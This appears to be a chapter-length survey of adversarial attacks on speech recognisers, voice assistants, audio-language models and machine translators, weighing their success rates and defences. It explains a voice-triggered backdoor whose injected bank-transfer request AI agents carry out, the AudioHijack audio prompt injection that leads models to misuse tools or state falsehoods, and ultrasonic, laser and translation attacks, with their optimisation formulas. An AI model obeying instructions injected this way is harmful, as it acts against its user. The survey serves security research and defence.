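Small changes to a recording often spoil an attack, so cleaning up or compressing every recording first is an easy defence, but attackers can adapt to it. Carlini and Wagner found that slight random noise or MP3 compression destroyed their original disturbances. When they included these changes in the search, they found disturbances that still worked but were louder, by about 10 decibels for noise and 15 for MP3 compression. An increase of 15 decibels multiplies the amplitude by 5.6, which would raise their average disturbance from 2.8% of the speech's amplitude to about 16%. Compression therefore makes an adaptive attack much easier to hear but doesn't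 prevent it, and people usually don't listen to the recordings that an automatic captioning system transcribes.

Randomised smoothing, which adds noise on purpose, might seem a natural choice for Whisper because the model tolerates noise so well. Olivier and Raj tried it on the base model:

| | No attack | Attack at 40 dB | Attack at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
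| Less added noise | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| More added noise | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

Even the milder version nearly tripled the word error rate on recordings that no one had attacked. The stronger one was worse in every column. The paper doesn't specify whether the attack took the added noise into account. If it didn't, the 21.4% overstates how well the defence works, since Carlini and Wagner's search had already coped with random noise. Smoothing's mathematical guarantee also covers only small changes to the existing sound, and the muting attack adds new sound before it.

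Olivier and Raj suggest adversarial training to make speech recognisers more robust, but it would take a lot of computing time. Their untargeted attack on Whisper's medium model took two minutes per clip on a powerful graphics processor. Whisper's 438,000 hours of English training audio make about 53 million clips of 30 seconds, so attacking each clip once would take one processor 200 years, or a thousand processors about ten weeks. Developers could use fewer steps per attack, but the model would then be trained against weaker attacks than a patient attacker can make.

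Because speech attacks transfer poorly between models, an operator can run two or more different recognisers and flag any recording on which their transcripts disagree. Raina and colleagues point out that this multiplies the computation required and that few operators do it. An attacker who knows which models are involved could also include all of them in the search for an attack, as the team did with several Whisper models. Muting is easier to catch, because a simple detector can tell whether a recording contains speech, and an empty transcript is suspicious if it does. That check does not catch attacks that replace one plausible sentence with another.

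### A voice that triggers a backdoor

If someone has tampered with the recogniser itself, the recording may contain nothing unusual. Researchers have built backdoors into speech models that are triggered by sounds such as ultrasonic tones, birdsong and footsteps, which someone has to get into the recording. In one study, researchers planted such a backdoor in Whisper and found they could counter it by removing everything that isn't speech before transcribing.

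*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a particular person's voice. The attacker needs some public recordings of the victim and access to the model while someone is fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular use). The backdoor then activates when the victim speaks, without further action by the attacker.

A recogniser normally learns to write the same words whoever says them. The team therefore began by training it to transcribe and to identify the speaker at the same time, with the combined loss

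$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{transcription}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{speaker}}$$

They then removed the part that identified the speaker. In the second phase, they gave the model recordings of the victim with false transcripts and recordings of other people with correct ones. The attack worked with two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning program.

The main target was the actor Judi Dench, and the false transcript was a fixed phrase. Whisper medium produced it for 90.2% of new recordings of her and 1.7% of recordings of other people. Parakeet, a recogniser from Nvidia, produced it for 97.0% of her recordings and none of the others. With four other actors as targets, Whisper produced it for between 50% and 68% of the target's recordings. Similar voices sometimes triggered the backdoor too. When Naomi Watts was the target, the speakers who sounded most like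 her triggered it 10.9% of the time. The tampering also raised Whisper's word error rate on one standard test from 6.7% to 13.2%, which an operator would notice if they compared the model with the original.

A subtler version added or removed a "not" and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. It worked on 35% of the recordings where such a change was possible, but on only 12.6% without the first phase. It also damaged ordinary transcription more, raising the error rate on the same test to 19.7%.

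In the most harmful version, the recogniser added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to whatever Dench said. The team passed the transcripts to AI agents with access to a simulated bank. Whisper inserted the request in 93.2% of her recordings. When it did, the agents made the transfer at rates from 47.9% (Claude Haiku) to 82.3% (Claude Opus). At the highest rate, about three in four of her recordings would lead to a transfer. (The abstract gives 96.9% and 87.5%, which don't match the detailed results.) As with the "Summarize with AI" buttons, the agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user.

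The simplest defence is to fine-tune the model again on clean speech. For Whisper, this cut the attack's success rate for two of the actors from 55% and 66% to at most 2.3%, even when the new recordings didn't include the victim. For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio-language model, fine-tuning on one set of clean recordings lowered the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%. Krčo and colleagues did not try to build a backdoor that would survive the extra training.

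They did test an adaptive attack against voice anonymisation, which disguises the speaker before the recogniser receives the recording. In the adaptive attack, the attacker includes anonymised recordings in the training. One anonymisation method shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps its rhythm and intonation. It reduced the attack's success rate on Whisper to 7.3% for Dev Patel and 3.4% for Naomi Watts, but the adaptive attack raised the rates to 74.0% and 99.1%. A second method transcribes the speech and has a program read it out in another voice. It reduced the success rate to zero, but the adaptive attack raised it to 64.4% and 52.6%. Since this method removes the victim's own voice, the model may have learned to react to the artificial one. If so, other people who use the same anonymiser would also trigger the backdoor, which would make it much easier to discover.

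## Voice commands that people nearby do not notice

On 12 April 2017, Burger King launched a 15-second television advertisement in which an employee says he has too little time to list everything in a Whopper, then asks, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" (Kell, 2017, *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*). The first two words activate Google's voice assistant, so a Google Home speaker near the television would start reading out Wikipedia's article on the burger. The campaign's award entry at Cannes Lions (2017) claims that it set off thousands of devices. Pranksters edited the article to list toenails and cyanide among the ingredients, according to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*, so they too could briefly influence what strangers' speakers read out.

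Google Home stopped responding to the advertisement within hours. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) reports that it still answered a person who asked the same question, so Google had probably blocked that particular recording. Neither Google's nor Amazon's speakers could yet tell one voice from another, so they still responded to anyone they picked up. Viewers could hear the advertisement, but later that year researchers gave voice assistants commands that people in the room could not hear.

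### Speech carried on ultrasound

People can't hear sound above about 20 kilohertz (kHz), and voice assistants filter it out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, got commands past the filter by exploiting a flaw in microphones. They started with an ordinary spoken command, a waveform $m(t)$, and used it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone:

$$s_{\text{in}}(t)=\big(1+m(t)\big)\cos(\omega t)$$

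Here $\omega$ sets the pitch of the tone. The result contains only frequencies close to that pitch, so people hear nothing. An ideal microphone would produce a signal in exact proportion to the air pressure, but real ones add a small squared term:

$$s_{\text{out}}=A\,s_{\text{in}}+B\,s_{\text{in}}^2$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants that depend on the microphone. Since $\cos^2(\omega t)$ equals $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(2\omega t)$, the squared term works out as

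$$s_{\text{in}}^2=\frac{(1+m)^2}{2}+\frac{(1+m)^2}{2}\cos(2\omega t)$$

The last part is at around twice the tone's frequency, and the device's filter removes it along with the original ultrasound. This leaves $(1+m)^2/2 = \tfrac12+m+\tfrac12m^2$, which is the sum of a constant, the spoken command $m$ and some distortion. The filter can't remove the command, because by then it is an electrical signal at normal speech frequencies.

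Zhang and colleagues checked this with a 2 kHz tone carried on a 20 kHz one. The sound in the air had components at 18, 20 and 22 kHz and none at 2 kHz, but the microphone's signal contained a 2 kHz component. In this attack, the speech recogniser therefore correctly transcribes a command that exists only inside the device, whereas the altered recordings in the previous section make a recogniser write something that nobody said.

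The team tested 16 device models, including iPhones, an Amazon Echo and an Audi, and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. Silent commands switched a phone to airplane mode, changed the navigation in the Audi, and started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, which would let an attacker listen in. Other commands dimmed the screen and lowered the volume to make the owner less likely to notice. Each type of attack worked on at least one of the seven systems, but not necessarily on every device.

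Voice matching offered limited protection. The Echo accepted its wake word, "Alexa", from anyone. Siri accepted "Hey Siri" only from the device's owner, but once active it typically carried out commands in any voice, so an attacker only had to imitate or replay the owner saying those two words.

Distance was a bigger obstacle, because DolphinAttack worked inaudibly only up to about 175 centimetres, according to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023). An attacker would have to walk past with a portable speaker or hide one near the victim's desk. Song and Mittal developed a similar attack at Princeton at the same time, and theirs worked from somewhat farther away. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports that it succeeded in every attempt on an Android phone at 3 metres and in 80% of attempts on an Echo at 2 metres.

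Raising the volume to extend the range can make the command audible, because loudspeakers have a squared term too and, at high power, turn part of the ultrasound back into audible sound. Another team avoided this by dividing the signal into narrow frequency bands and playing them through 61 separate speakers. Squaring mixes only the frequencies that pass through the same speaker, so each speaker leaked only very low tones that are hard to hear. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports that this extended the range to about 7.6 metres, though windows and other barriers shorten it.

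### Lasers and the victim's own speakers

The small microphones in phones and smart speakers also respond to light as if it were sound. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser at the microphone's opening and varied the beam's brightness in step with the waveform of a spoken command. A beam of 5 milliwatts, about as strong as a laser pointer's, was enough to control many smart speakers, while phones and tablets needed about 60 milliwatts.

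The attack worked along a 110-metre corridor, the longest distance the team could test safely, and also through closed windows and from another building. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and has to aim precisely at a small hole. A clear view also lets the attacker see the lights on a smart speaker, which show whether it has accepted a command. An infrared beam would be invisible to the owner, and Alexa's whisper mode would keep the spoken reply quiet.

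Sugawara and colleagues used light to unlock a front door, open a garage, shop online at the owner's expense, and unlock and start cars linked to the owner's Google account. Many of the systems did not check who was speaking. Some required a PIN but allowed repeated guesses, and a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities. The team reported the findings to Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Tesla, Ford and others before publishing them on an agreed date in November 2019.

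An attacker who uses a laser or an ultrasonic speaker must bring it within range of the target. In 2023, Xia, Chen and Xu removed that requirement in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* by using the victim's loudspeaker. Their commands lie between 16 and 20 kHz, which ordinary speakers can play, so an attacker can deliver them over the internet as a sound clip. The clip can activate the assistant on the device that plays it or on another device nearby. The paper covers Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana.

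More people can hear the lower pitch. Zhang and colleagues had avoided 18 to 20 kHz because children can still hear it, and many young adults can hear 16 kHz. Headphones should block most of the attack, since the sound has to travel from the speaker to a microphone.

Manufacturers could prevent many of these attacks by changing the hardware. A microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound would be more effective than the filter in current devices, which acts after the microphone has already recreated the command. A cover that lets in sound but not light would stop a laser. A device with several microphones could also compare their signals, because a voice reaches all of them and a narrow beam may reach only one. These changes wouldn't help people who already own a vulnerable device. Near-ultrasound is also harder to filter out because microphones are designed to record it.

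An update can add detection software to existing devices. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier could distinguish ordinary speech from commands recovered from ultrasound. Such a classifier might use traces like the distortion term $\tfrac12m^2$, though an adaptive attack may be able to reduce that term.

### Hijacking an assistant through a recording

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) describes AudioHijack, an attack on audio-language models, which take in sound directly. A better microphone would not stop it. The attacker alters a recording that someone else will give to an assistant, perhaps to get a summary of a meeting or the name of a song, but never sees or changes that person's request. The attack is the audio counterpart of an instruction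 hidden in an email.

The recording doesn't contain a hidden voice. Instead, the attacker calculates a change to the sound that makes the model begin its reply with chosen words, such as a request to download a file. Once the model has begun such a request, it tends to complete it, and the surrounding software then carries it out. In slightly simplified notation, the search looks for the altered recording $\hat x$ that solves

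$$\min_{\hat x}\;\mathbb E_{c}\big[L\big(M(\hat x,c),\,r\big)\big]+\alpha\,\|\hat x-x*\delta_0\|_2+\beta\,\max\{\kappa-W,\,0\}$$

The first term measures how far the model's reply $M(\hat x,c)$ is from the chosen reply $r$, averaged over many user requests $c$. The second keeps the recording close to the original $x$ with a natural room echo $\delta_0$ added. The third involves $W$, the model's attention to the recording. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms.

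The gradient is hard to calculate for some audio-language models because they convert sound into tokens by replacing each short stretch with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Suppose the list has two entries, 0 and 1, and a stretch of sound has the value 0.2. The model chooses 0, and it still chooses 0 if the attacker raises the value to 0.3. The gradient is therefore zero, so the attacker cannot use it to decide how to change the sound.

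Chen and colleagues estimated a gradient by replacing the strict choice with a mixture in which nearer entries get larger shares. In a simple version, raising the value from 0.2 to 0.3 increases entry 1's share from about 35% to 40%, so the attacker can tell that a higher value moves the model towards entry 1. The team used the mixture only to work out which way to adjust the sound, and kept the strict choice when computing the model's reply.

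The attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask. Averaging over many requests helps, as averaging over many simulated rooms did with loudspeakers. In tests on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, recordings prepared with a single request worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the misbehaviour, while those prepared with many requests worked on more than 77%.

When a model computes its next token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that token contributes. The team found that in failed attacks, the user's request had drawn attention away from the recording. The third term in the formula therefore adds a penalty whenever the recording's share of attention, $W$, falls below a floor $\kappa$. This raised the success rate by 1 to 14 percentage points for recordings prepared with many requests, and by 11 to 33 points for those prepared with one.

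Finally, the change should not make a listener suspicious. Most earlier attacks added a faint noise. AudioHijack gives each short piece of the recording a slightly different artificial echo, and the search keeps these echoes similar to those of a real room. The result should sound like a recording made in a room with hard walls. The echo is audible but doesn't seem out of place, although news reports called the sounds inaudible.

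Chen and colleagues used automatic measures of sound quality as evidence that people would not notice the alterations. The signal-to-noise ratio was between 28.6 and 30.1 decibels, so the difference between the recordings had 3% to 4% of the sound's amplitude. But they compared the altered recordings with versions that already had a natural echo, which leaves out the effect of adding an echo. They state that no human subjects took part in any of the experiments, whereas Qin and colleagues had tested their altered speech on listeners.

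### How often the attack worked

The team tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour in 13 models with public weights. The altered recordings made a model say it heard nothing, refuse a harmless request, state a falsehood, pass on a link the attacker chose, adopt a strange persona or misuse a tool. For each model and each chosen reply, they altered one 15-second recording and tried it with 100 requests that they had not used to prepare it.

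Average success ranged from 79%, for reading the user's calendar and emailing it to the attacker, to 96%, for an unwanted web search. Both were tests of tool misuse, which covered only the three models that can use tools. The averages for the other five misbehaviours, over all 13 models, were between 84% and 94%.

SpeechGPT was a clear exception to the averages, as attacks on it succeeded in only 15% to 42% of trials. Its list of audio tokens has just 1,000 entries, compared with more than 16,300 for two other models that turn sound into tokens, so an attacker has fewer ways to adjust the input. A short list is a weak defence, though, because it also discards detail that a model needs to understand speech.

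Longer recordings weakened the attack. When the team altered 15 seconds of a one-minute clip, the smallest model reported no sound in 97% of trials. For a ten-minute clip, the rate was 58% with 15 seconds altered and 89% with 30 seconds altered. Preparing the one-minute clip took 32 minutes on two powerful graphics processors.

The researchers then sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. They didn't have the agents' weights, so they prepared the recordings on public models from the same families. For each misbehaviour, they chose 50 recordings that had worked on the public model.

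| Misbehaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it hears nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The team chose recordings that had already worked, so these figures measure how well a successful attack transfers, and an untested recording would do worse. The public versions of the Microsoft agent and Voxtral Mini are very close to the commercial ones. Voxtral Small processes sound the same way as Voxtral Mini but has a much larger language model, and the attack usually worked less well on it. A link is especially hard to transfer because one wrong character makes it useless.

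Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attacks still transfer poorly between model families. An attacker therefore needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one. This protects companies that keep their models private, unless they built them on a public one.

The researchers sent the files directly to the agents over the internet and report no test of playing a recording through a loudspeaker to a microphone. They leave phones, smart speakers and other complete products to future work. Futurism nevertheless described a background podcast hijacking a smart speaker. That might be possible, but a real room would add its own echoes to the artificial ones, and even simulated echoes had stopped Carlini and Wagner's recordings from working. The tests are much better evidence of a danger to people who upload a recording or let an agent fetch audio from messages and websites on its own.

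The team reported the flaw to both companies. According to Futurism, Microsoft thanked the researchers but pointed out that they had tested the model directly, whereas developers usually build it into applications and can add further protections. Mistral did not reply to IEEE Spectrum's request for comment. Microsoft's point is fair, but it leaves protection to each developer, and neither company has published a test of how well such protections work against this attack.

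### Defences for voice agents

No one had designed a defence for this attack, so Chen and colleagues adapted several from other uses. They warned the model about injected instructions and showed it examples, which lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most misbehaviours. They had prepared the recordings without the warning in place, so the rate might fall even less for an attack adapted to it.

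Asking the model to check its own reply against the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary replies. The check detected some obviously malicious replies but almost never detected a false claim that the recording was silent, because that claim looks like an honest answer to the request.

Another way to detect an attack is to hide part of the recording from the model and see how much the reply changes, since a calculated disturbance may stop working when part of it is missing. When set to make both kinds of error equally often, this test missed between 21% and 36% of attacks and flagged the same share of harmless recordings. Distorting the sound and comparing the replies did little better than guessing. The artificial echoes probably survived the distortion, whereas faint added noise often does not.

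The most successful detector looked for a pattern that AudioHijack leaves inside the model, because the attack works partly by drawing the model's attention to the recording and away from the user's request. A simple classifier found 93% of the altered recordings, and 98% of those it flagged were altered. The team then tried an adaptive attack that steered attention less strongly. The detector found only 69% of those recordings, and 90% of its alarms were correct, while the attack's success fell by no more than 10 points. Running the detector also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which a developer who rents the model over the internet normally doesn't have.

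An agent can also limit the damage by asking the user to confirm before it acts. Voxtral-Mini often did this without any added defence when a recording told it to email the user's calendar, which is the main reason the attack succeeded against it only 59% of the time. Confirmation is less useful against ultrasound or a laser if the user can confirm by voice, because the attacker can inject a "yes" as easily as the original command. Confirming with a button or through a message on the user's phone would be safer, but less convenient than speaking.

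Developers could also separate the request from the recording, as some defences for text agents do, and prevent anything in the recording from triggering a tool. This is fairly easy when the user types a request and uploads a file. It is harder in a live conversation, where the same microphone picks up both the user's voice and a video playing in the room.

The two families of attack therefore need different repairs:

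| | Ultrasound, near-ultrasound and lasers | AudioHijack |
|---|---|---|
| What it exploits | Microphones that turn ultrasound or light into speech signals | A model that reacts to calculated changes in a recording |
| What the attacker needs | Equipment within range, or a sound clip that plays near the device | The weights of the model or a close relative, and a recording that the assistant will process |
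| What the assistant receives | A normal spoken command | A recording with a slight echo |
| Possible fix | Better microphones and filters, detection of distortion, checks on who is speaking | Monitoring of attention, separation of recordings from requests, limits on tools |

Retraining a model to resist AudioHijack would not stop laser attacks, because the laser delivers a command that the model is supposed to recognize. A company that sells voice assistants that use audio-language models has to defend against both.

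No published account of these attacks documents a criminal using one. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes AudioHijack as a demonstration by researchers. Doug Szajda, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond, has said that attempts to trick commercial voice systems are still mainly proofs of concept. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no crimes have occurred, because a victim who never heard the command may blame an unexplained purchase or phone call on a stolen password or a faulty device.

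## Altered sentences that break a translation

A few swapped letters could once ruin a machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems that translated TED talks from German, French and Czech into English. They made five noisy versions of each text. The first swapped two neighbouring letters inside every word of four or more letters, so that "noise" became "nosie". The second shuffled all the letters of each word, the third shuffled all but the first and last, and the fourth replaced one letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard. The fifth used real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' essays. It changed only the words for which the researchers had found such a mistake, about 40% of the words in the German test.

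The table gives BLEU scores for German. Nematus translates pieces of words, while the other two systems read individual letters.

| System | Clean text | Two letters swapped | Keyboard typos | All letters shuffled | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |

A German speaker easily translated a scrambled paragraph that all three systems failed to translate. People recognise a word with two letters out of place, but a system that works with pieces of words may split the word into pieces that rarely or never appeared together in its training data.

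Real mistakes lowered Google Translate's score for German from 38.7 to 18.6, and accepting the first suggestion from Google's spell checker raised it only to 25.0. In Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of possible word endings, the corrections made the translation slightly worse.

Training on noisy text helped more, but mainly against the same kind of noise. After training on keyboard typos, charCNN translated German text with typos as well as it translated clean text, but it scored only 13.9 on text with real mistakes. After training on a mixture of shuffled letters, typos and real mistakes, it scored about 30 on every kind of noise, but its score on clean text fell from 34.8 to 31.3. Researchers disagree about whether artificial errors prepare a system for real ones. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports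 that they do, at least for text with many misspellings.

### Choosing the most damaging edit

In 2017, a mistranslation by Facebook led to a man's wrongful arrest. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and the software translated it as "attack them". *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) reports that the software mistook the word for another that differed by one character. That error was an accident, but an attacker with a system's weights can search for one-character changes that cause similar errors.

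The attacker estimates how much replacing a letter would change the loss $J$ by subtracting the old letter's embedding (its list of numbers) from the new letter's and multiplying the difference by the gradient of $J$. Eric Wallace and his colleagues used the same estimate to find universal triggers for language models.

Suppose a system uses two numbers per letter. The letter *a* in a source word has the embedding (0.2, 0.5), and the gradient at that position is (2, −1). The attacker considers replacing it with *e*, at (0.6, 0.4), or *o*, at (0.1, 0.1):

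$$a\to e:\quad (0.4)(2)+(-0.1)(-1)=0.9$$

$$a\to o:\quad (-0.1)(2)+(-0.4)(-1)=0.2$$

The letter *e* looks like the better choice. A sentence of 60 letters has 1,500 possible single-letter replacements in a 26-letter alphabet, and one gradient calculation estimates the effect of them all. Without the gradient, the attacker would have to run the system on each altered sentence.

The estimate relies on the loss changing in a straight line between the two embeddings, which is only roughly true. Ebrahimi and his co-authors found a rank correlation of 0.61 between the estimated and actual increases in loss. An attacker can therefore use the estimates to shortlist edits and then check which of them does the most harm.

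Using the gradient to choose edits hardly helped when the goal was only to spoil a translation. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced one letter in every German word, the BLEU score fell to 4.5 with replacements chosen using the gradient and to 6.9 with random ones. The two methods did about equally well when letters were deleted or swapped.

The gradient helped far more when the attack had a specific goal. To remove one chosen word from the translation of a German text, the gradient-based attack changed 1.9 letters on average, while the random attack changed 6.5. Such an attack could remove a "not", or protect privacy by making sensitive words hard to translate automatically.

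Replacing a word with one the attacker chose was harder. In one example, altering the German word for "psychotherapist" made the system translate it as "psychopath". The attack succeeded most often when the new word was originally the system's second most likely choice. For the hundredth most likely word, the success rate was less than a tenth as high.

### When a changed translation is correct

If someone changes "the shop opens at nine" to "the shop opens at five", a correct translation of the new sentence will no longer match the reference translation of the original. Many early studies measured only the fall in the BLEU score, so they could count correct translations of altered sentences as successful attacks.

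Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an adversarial edit should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. They combined the two requirements in one score:

$$S=s_{\text{src}}(x,\hat x)+d_{\text{tgt}},\qquad d_{\text{tgt}}=\frac{s_{\text{tgt}}(y,y_M)-s_{\text{tgt}}(y,\hat y_M)}{s_{\text{tgt}}(y,y_M)}$$

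Here $x$ is the original sentence, $\hat x$ is the altered one, $y$ is a human translation of $x$, and $y_M$ and $\hat y_M$ are the system's translations of $x$ and $\hat x$. Each $s$ measures similarity from 0 to 1, and $d_{\text{tgt}}$ is 0 if the translation gets no worse. An attack succeeds if $S$ is above 1, because the edit has then damaged the translation more than the source.

The team measured similarity with chrF, which compares short sequences of letters. On altered French sentences, chrF scores correlated more strongly with human ratings than BLEU scores did (0.59 against 0.42).

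One attack misspelt three words in a French sentence about reinvesting money in more lawsuits. The altered sentence kept a similarity of 0.81 to the original, but its translation shrank to "de plus", which isn't English, and lost 84% of its score. Adding 0.81 and 0.84 gives 1.65, so the attack clearly succeeded.

By this measure, the same method failed on a sentence that meant "It was in July 1969". Two misspellings lowered the source's similarity to 0.54, and the translation's score did not fall, so $S$ was 0.54. Yet the new translation, "This is. in 1969", left out the month. The chrF score probably did not reflect the damage because the human translation also began with "This is", while the system's earlier translation began with "This was". The misspellings also lowered the source's similarity sharply because the sentence was short, although a French reader would still have understood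 it. The criterion is sensible, but an automatic score is an unreliable way to apply it to single sentences.

Michel and colleagues compared three attacks over thousands of sentences, and only the one that swapped letters inside words consistently averaged above 1. The attack that could use any replacement word averaged just under 1 against one French-to-English system, so the translations lost no more meaning than the source sentences did.

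The distinction also matters for adversarial training, because pairing a sentence whose meaning has changed with the old translation teaches the system a mistake. Training that French-to-English system only on unrestricted edits lowered its chrF score on clean text from 55.7 to 53.4 and made it slightly more vulnerable to swapped letters. Training only on swapped letters reduced that attack's damage from 23.6% to 15.7%, with almost no loss on clean text.

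Researchers later looked for edits that readers would be even less likely to notice. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis that includes this study, cites an attack that replaces characters with others that look the same on screen but have different computer codes.

### Copying a commercial translator

Outsiders can train a surrogate model of Google Translate on its translations, without access to its weights. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, did this with Google, Bing and Systran. For English to German, they collected translations of about 4.5 million English sentences. They estimated that the data could cost an attacker as little as $10, not counting the computing power to train the copy.

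They then used the gradient method on the copies and tried the resulting sentences on the real services. In a *word flip*, they altered the source so that one word of the translation became its opposite. They also searched for gibberish that the system would translate as a threat or an insult.

| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the service (BLEU) | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Quality of the copy (BLEU) | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
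| Word flips that worked on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Share of those that also worked on the service | 22% | 12% | 23% |
| Gibberish attacks that worked on the copy | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Share of those that also worked on the service | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

The copies were nearly as good as the originals, both on the team's news text and on TED talks, where they scored within 0.9 BLEU of the services. A copy of Google's Nepali-to-English system scored 22.0, compared with 22.1 for Google's own system and 15.1 for the best public one.

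The attacks transferred much less well than the translation quality did. Attempts to flip a word worked about 19% of the time on Google (87.5% × 22%), 18% on Systran and 10% on Bing. These rates are low for an attacker who needs one particular sentence to fail, but high enough for someone who can try many sentences and publish the worst result. In one published example, changing a single number in a sentence about dangerous heat made Google give the temperature as 22 °C.

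Attacks prepared on the copy of the service worked on Google about twice as often as attacks prepared on an ordinary model trained on public translations, which worked 8.8% of the time.

The team also looked for phrases that would work with any sentence. When one was added to the end of a text, Bing dropped the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 tests. Another changed Systran's translations so much that their BLEU score against its own earlier output was 5.5, compared with about 60 when random tokens were added. The phrases were nonsense, so readers of the source text would have noticed them. The attacks worked in April 2020, and Wallace and colleagues reported them to all three companies, so the results are weak evidence of how the services behave today.

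They also proposed a defence against copying. The service generates 100 alternative translations of each sentence and discards those that differ too much from its first choice. It then picks the remaining translation most likely to push a copy's training in the wrong direction. To predict this, it calculates gradients on several models of its own, since it has no access to the attacker's.

In a simulation, the defence lowered the copy's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the service's own score from 34.6 to 33.8. At the strictest setting, the share of gibberish attacks that transferred fell from 38% to 27%. No such defence is likely to reach zero, because 11.5% of attacks transferred even between two models trained on separate halves of the data. All customers would get slightly worse translations, and the service would need far more computing for each one. The simulated attackers trained their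 copies in the usual way, so the test doesn't show how the defence would fare against an adaptive attack.

### Fluent attacks and missing sentences

A human reader or a simple filter can catch misspellings and nonsense phrases, so newer attacks try to produce sentences that read normally. *TransFool* (Dolamic, 2023) describes a white-box attack that combines several goals in one formula, including making the translation worse and preserving the meaning of the source. The attack adjusts the embeddings freely and then moves them to those of real tokens, a step known as gradient projection. It also uses a language model's representation of the words to keep the sentence fluent. In automatic and human evaluations, TransFool improved on earlier attacks in success rate, similarity of meaning and fluency. It also worked against models the attacker had no access to.

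Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, inserted one ordinary-looking word between two sentences so that the system translated the first and skipped the second. If $x$ is the first sentence, $t$ the one to hide and $\omega$ the inserted word, the attack looks for

$$\min_{\omega}\;\mathcal L_f\big(x\,\Vert\,\omega\,\Vert\,t,\;f(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal L_{\text{LM}}\big(x\,\Vert\,\omega\,\Vert\,t\big)<\beta$$

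The symbol $\Vert$ joins the pieces of text, and $f(x)$ is the translation of the first sentence alone. The loss $\mathcal L_f$ is therefore low when the system translates the whole text as if the second sentence weren't there. $\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ is a language model's measure of how unnatural the text is, and $\beta$ is the upper limit on that measure.

The search starts with a random word, uses the gradient to adjust its embedding and lists the real words closest to the result. It picks the word from this list that makes the text sound most natural, then checks whether the second sentence has disappeared from the translation. If not, it repeats the process.

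The team tried to hide five sentences, such as a confession to planting a bomb, from two openly available systems that translated English news into French and German. The attack worked in more than half of cases, about as often as an adapted version of Wallace's phrase, but it produced much more natural text.

They counted an attack as successful if the translation was within five token edits of the translation of the first sentence alone. This threshold is lenient for the shortest hidden sentence, which had three words, because an output that translated it in full might still come close to passing. But the similarity scores were near perfect in every test, which suggests that the hidden sentences usually disappeared.

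The attacker needs access to the system's weights and has to find a new word for each pair of sentences. One reported example also worked on DeepL, a commercial service, but a single example gives no success rate. This attack is harder for a reader who relies on the translation to spot than a garbled sentence, because the text is fluent and nothing indicates that part of it is missing. Whoever wrote the original text can also plausibly deny having hidden anything.

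### Newer systems cope better with noise

Other researchers found translators harder to disrupt. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev, 2023) compared several attacks on two systems, Marian and mBART. The translation generally changed about as much as the source had, so the systems were mostly translating the altered sentences faithfully.

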